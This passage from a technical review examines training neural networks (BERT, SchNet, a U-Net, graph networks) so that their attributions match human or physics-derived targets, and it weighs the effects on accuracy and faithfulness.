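Overlap quadrupled, while accuracy rose by only 0.006, which is less than the variation between training runs. The figures for ordinary BERT come from an earlier paper. The third row suggests that the model did not rely more on the words it highlighted. This is unsurprising because the target applied to only one of BERT's 144 attention heads, and information can reach the output through the others. The last row shows a possible drawback that is not visible in overall accuracy, although the model became better at telling toxic posts about identity groups from normal posts that mention none.

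Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, trained the attention of four language models on marked words, using six text datasets. The marked words sometimes helped on unfamiliar topics, especially for BERT, but the results varied by task and model. *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (2024) reports a less favourable result, in which, with one exception, no classifier was best at both prediction and agreement with the marked words. Its method was more restricted because it trained only the last layer, which leaves little freedom to change the explanation without changing the output.

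For larger language models, the target can come from the model itself. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) describes fine-tuning that brings the attributions for a model's answer closer to those for its written explanation of that answer. Accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. Three people rated the plausibility of 80 written explanations. Their average rating was 2.92 out of 3 before fine-tuning and 2.88 after, so readers' ratings could not be used to tell whether the attributions had changed.

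### Evidence outside the marked region

Annotators often disagree about which words or pixels matter, and the rule for combining their marks can change the target considerably. Suppose one annotator marks words 1 to 4 of a post, another marks words 3 to 6, and a third marks only word 4. The target has six words if it includes every marked word, two if it includes only those marked by most annotators, and one if it includes only those marked by all three. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) criticises merging marks in this way for hate speech. People can reasonably disagree about both the label and the words that support it, so a single mask makes one of several defensible readings look like the only correct one.

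Even annotators who agree can leave out useful evidence. They mark what they would mention to justify an answer, which may not include everything that helps to find it. Kamp and colleagues compared models' confidence on whole texts and on the marked words alone. BERT was generally more confident with the whole text. This suggests that the other words also contributed, though a list of isolated words is an unusual input for a language model.

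The bicycle photographs show why accuracy can't be used to decide whether such evidence is legitimate. Suppose a bicycle is so blurred that, judging by its own pixels, it is equally likely to be a bicycle or not, but a person's riding posture makes a bicycle four times as likely as no bicycle. A network that uses the posture gives the bicycle a probability of 80 per cent, while one that has learned to use only the box gives it 50 per cent. The posture is good evidence for sorting holiday photographs, so the target does harm there, but it is a shortcut for finding abandoned bicycles, where the target helps. The annotation and the loss of accuracy on ordinary test photographs are the same in both cases.

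Test images with misleading context, as in Waterbirds, can measure how much a network depends on context, but people still have to decide whether the network will be used on such images. That can be difficult to decide for medical scans. A radiologist may draw a box around a patch of fluid but also consider the position of the heart, and a target that permits only the patch would train the network to ignore the heart's position.

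## Case studies with targets from chemistry and mechanics

In some scientific problems, researchers can derive the target from theory instead of relying on annotators.

### A reference value for molecular energy

Letzgus and colleagues applied retraining to SchNet, a neural network that predicts a molecule's properties from the types and positions of its atoms. They used it to predict atomization energy, the energy required to separate a molecule into its atoms, for molecules from QM9, a dataset of about 130,000 small organic molecules.

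A separate atom has zero energy on this scale, so chemists attribute the energy to the bonds. They also expect a bond to contribute more if it has a higher order, meaning its two atoms share more pairs of electrons. Breaking a typical single bond between carbon atoms takes about 3.6 electronvolts (eV), compared with 6.4 for a double bond and 8.7 for a triple bond.

Letzgus and colleagues computed attributions with GNN-LRP, a version of LRP for networks that work on graphs, such as atoms joined by bonds. It scores "walks", the routes that information takes through the molecule from layer to layer. Each step leads to another atom or, as *Peering inside the black box* (2024) explains, back to the same one. The walk scores add up to the prediction and can be combined into one score for each atom and each bond.

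With a reference value of zero, the atoms received most of the attribution, which made it hard to tell strong bonds from weak ones. Letzgus and colleagues therefore chose a new reference, the mean energy per atom in molecules with only single bonds. Pulling apart ethane, one such molecule, takes about 29.3 eV, or 3.66 eV for each of its eight atoms. Ethene has six atoms and a double bond, and takes about 23.4 eV. If ethane alone set the reference, ethene's six atoms would account for 22.0 eV, leaving only 1.4 eV to explain.

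The retrained network had a mean absolute error of 0.015 eV, compared with 0.017 eV for the original. Both are close to the 0.013 eV that *SchNet* (2017), the paper that introduced the network, reports for QM9. In a heat map of paracetamol, the double bond and the aromatic ring now stood out, while single bonds had low scores. The low scores result partly from the chosen reference, which subtracts the energy of a typical molecule with single bonds.

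Letzgus and colleagues then averaged the attributions over 100 randomly chosen molecules. Atoms contributed less after retraining. Attribution rose with bond order, as chemists expect, in both the original and retrained networks, but retraining made this pattern easier to see.

### Why energies do not fix the split between atoms and bonds

Moving attribution from atoms to bonds makes the explanation more plausible to a chemist, but the data do not show that the earlier split was wrong. As Chong, Grasselli and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of Local Predictions in Atomistic Machine Learning Models*, point out, only the total energy has a rigorous definition. They calculate how much the training loss rises if one atom's predicted energy has to change by ε:

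ε² / (2φᵀH⁻¹φ)

Here φ contains the derivatives of that atom's energy with respect to the weights, and H contains the second derivatives of the loss. The formula has the same form as the one for the increase in loss from imposing a target in linear regression. If every training structure contains two types of atom in the same ratio, the model can shift energy from one type to the other with almost no increase in loss. Adding a structure with only one type makes both energies much more certain.

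A similar exchange is possible between atoms and bonds. If every bond gains 1 eV for each electron pair it shares, while every carbon atom loses 2 eV and every hydrogen atom loses 0.5 eV, the total stays the same for any hydrocarbon in which carbon forms four bonds and hydrogen one. In ethane, for example, the bonds gain 7 eV and the atoms lose 7 eV. In ethene, both figures are 6 eV. Similar corrections work for other elements. The reverse exchange could even make bond scores fall as bond order rises. Training on isolated atoms, whose energy is zero, would prevent such exchanges in a simple additive model, but QM9 contains no isolated atoms.

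### The stretched bond

In another test, Letzgus and colleagues took one molecule, C₅H₇N₃O, and lengthened its carbon–oxygen bond by 0.4 Å, roughly 30 per cent. A stretched molecule is less stable, so pulling it apart should take less energy. The original network predicted that this energy would drop by 1.45 eV, and the retrained one predicted 2.46 eV. Both networks correctly predicted a decrease, but their predictions differ by 1.01 eV, about 60 times the original network's average error on ordinary molecules.

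The two networks' predictions for ordinary molecules must be much closer. If their errors on the same molecules average 0.017 and 0.015 eV, their predictions differ by at most 0.032 eV on average. Retraining therefore preserved accuracy on ordinary molecules but changed the function elsewhere. This one molecule refutes the assumption that equally accurate networks compute the same function, but it cannot show how often or how far they diverge. Letzgus and colleagues give no quantum-chemical value for the stretched molecule, so it is also unclear which network's prediction was more accurate there.

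The QM9 dataset contains molecules only in their relaxed shapes, so it barely constrains what a network predicts for a stretched bond. In *Are Neural Scaling Laws Leading Quantum Chemistry Astray?*, Lee and Dieng (2025) trained SchNet networks of several sizes on stable molecules. More data steadily reduced the error on other stable molecules. But when they varied the bond length of H₂, the predicted energy curve had the wrong shape, and more data did not help.

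In *Uncertainty Quantification in Graph Neural Networks with Shallow Ensembles*, Vinchurkar, Abdelmaqsoud and Kitchin (2025) gave SchNet 64 outputs that each predict the same energy, and trained it on QM9. The outputs agreed best when the bond between two carbon atoms had its normal length, and disagreed more as the researchers stretched or compressed it. Two SchNet networks could therefore disagree about a stretched bond even with the same reference value. To isolate the effect of the reference, researchers would need another copy, retrained in the same way but with a reference of zero.

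A test in *The Design Space of E(3)-Equivariant Atom-Centered Interatomic Potentials* (2022) gives some reason to expect an effect. In the test, a hydrogen atom moves away from an oxygen atom. Networks with a shifted energy reference predicted an energy barrier of about 1 eV, compared with 4 eV from a quantum-chemical calculation.

### Whether the new explanation describes the original network

For the stretched molecule, the new explanation cannot correctly explain the original network. Stretching a bond does not change the number of atoms, so the reference value stays the same. By conservation, the retrained network's attributions must fall by 2.46 eV in total, but the original network's prediction fell by only 1.45 eV. For relaxed molecules, the totals nearly match, though the two networks may still compute similar energies from different features.

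The heat maps from this test looked much better after retraining. Scores around the stretched bond fell sharply and some became negative, whereas the original network's heat map hardly changed. Letzgus and colleagues see this as an advantage of the new reference value. But the retrained network also predicted a larger drop in energy. The original network's predicted drop of 1.45 eV is small compared with a total energy of tens of electronvolts, so it would be hard to see in a heat map. Subtracting the original network's heat map for the relaxed molecule from its heat map for the stretched molecule would remove most of the contribution from the total energy and show, without retraining, whether the original network also attributes the change to the bond.

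If retraining is necessary, the training data could include stretched and compressed molecules. The original network can supply the target energies, so this takes no new quantum-chemical calculations.

### A stress field as the target

Talies and colleagues use a U-Net, a network that labels every pixel of an image, to locate crack tips. Its input is displacement data from cracked aluminium sheets under load. An ordinary U-Net's heat map followed the path of the crack, where measurement errors are common, but Talies and colleagues wanted it to highlight the stressed material around the tip.

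They computed the target as follows:

1. They fitted four terms of the Williams series, an equation for the stress around a crack, to measured displacements. In the leading term, stress is proportional to 1/√r at distance r from the tip, so it halves at four times the distance.
2. They combined the stresses in different directions, σ₁₁, σ₂₂ and σ₁₂, into one number per point, the von Mises stress √(σ₁₁² + σ₂₂² − σ₁₁σ₂₂ + 3σ₁₂²).
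3. They used crack tips marked by hand to position this field in each image.
4. They converted the stresses to values between 0 and 1. The binary target is 1 above 162 megapascals (MPa) and 0 elsewhere. The gradual target rises from 0 at 75 MPa to 1 at 162 MPa, so a point at 100 MPa gets 0.29.

For simplicity, every image uses the same fitted field, although the stress around a real crack changes with its length and the load.

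Training began with random weights and used only the labels for 30 epochs, because a heat map has to be meaningful before it can be corrected. For the next 370 epochs, the objective was

Dice loss + 2 · (1 − cosine similarity)

The cosine similarity compares the target with a heat map from Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM. The Dice loss is 1 minus twice the overlap between the predicted and true regions, divided by their combined size. When the regions are small, even small errors raise this loss a lot. The crack tip is a square of 5 by 5 pixels in the training labels but 3 by 3 in the validation labels, so a perfectly centred 5 by 5 prediction would have a validation loss of 0.47. Talies and colleagues found that too large a weight on the explanation loss ruined the predictions within a few epochs, and the networks rarely recovered.

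### Accuracy and faithfulness with the stress target

For comparison, Talies and colleagues also trained networks without any target and networks with deliberately misleading targets in one or two corners of the image. They trained ten networks in each group. The labelled data came from a single specimen, with the right side used for training and the left for validation.

Talies and colleagues had no labels for two further specimens, so for these they measured how often a network marked exactly one connected region. This is a weak test because the region can be in the wrong place. All groups did this in at least 97 per cent of images of one specimen, so the table shows only the other. To compute the deletion score, which measures faithfulness, they added noise to the pixels with the highest attribution first and recorded how quickly the prediction changed. A lower score is better.

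| Target | Validation loss | One region marked | Deletion score after 30 epochs | Final deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress, binary | 0.67 | 94% | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Stress, gradual | 0.67 | 67% | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| One corner | 0.70 | 78% | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Two corners | 0.72 | 85% | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| None | 0.72 | 86% | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Both stress targets improved validation loss and faithfulness. Longer training cannot explain the better deletion scores, because networks with corner targets trained for just as long and their scores got worse. On the unfamiliar specimen, the binary stress target did best, but the gradual one, which preserves more of the stress field, did worst and varied widely between runs. Together, the two stress targets were not significantly better on that specimen than no target.

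The corner targets moved the heat maps away from the crack without making the predictions worse. Talies and colleagues suggest that even the corners contain some information about the stress around the tip, and that avoiding the noisy crack path may help. The worse deletion scores indicate that these heat maps had become less faithful. Measuring only explanation fit and accuracy would have missed this.

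It is less clear that the physics caused the improvement. The stress targets are centred on the hand-marked crack tip, which the network has to find, so they repeat the label over a larger area. The corner targets contain no information about the tip's position. A plain disc around the tip would be a better control. If it worked as well as the stress field, the benefit would come from the extra information about location.

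The validation losses are also optimistic, because Talies and colleagues used the same images to choose the best epoch and to report the result. They did this for all groups, but it can favour a group whose loss fluctuates more between epochs. Ten runs per group reduce the influence of random starting weights, but they cannot show whether the accuracy gain would recur with labelled images from another specimen.

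### Targets from pairs of similar molecules

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ACES-GNN*, tested an explanation target from chemistry on 30 datasets of molecules that act on different proteins. They used activity cliffs, which are pairs of very similar molecules whose potencies differ at least tenfold. They assumed that the atoms that differ between the two molecules should explain the difference in potency. One part of the explanation loss penalises the network if the total attribution of these atoms is higher in the less potent molecule. Another part pushes the total attribution of the shared atoms towards zero.

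A target of zero for the shared atoms makes sense for the difference between two molecules, but not for the potency of either one. Suppose the potencies are 8 and 6 on a logarithmic scale. The differing atoms explain the gap of 2, but the shared atoms may be essential for reaching even 6. If attributions had to add up to the prediction, a target of zero for the shared atoms would leave the differing atoms to account for the full 8 in one molecule and the full 6 in the other. The method avoids this problem because it uses Grad-CAM, whose scores do not have to add up to the output.

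With the target, attributions pointed in the right direction more often on 28 of the 30 datasets. The root-mean-square error for molecules in activity cliffs fell significantly, but the mean absolute error did not, which suggests the main benefit was fewer very large errors. Datasets with larger gains in explanation quality tended to have larger gains in accuracy (correlation 0.56). But performance fell on a few datasets, so a study of only one protein could have found either a benefit or a loss.
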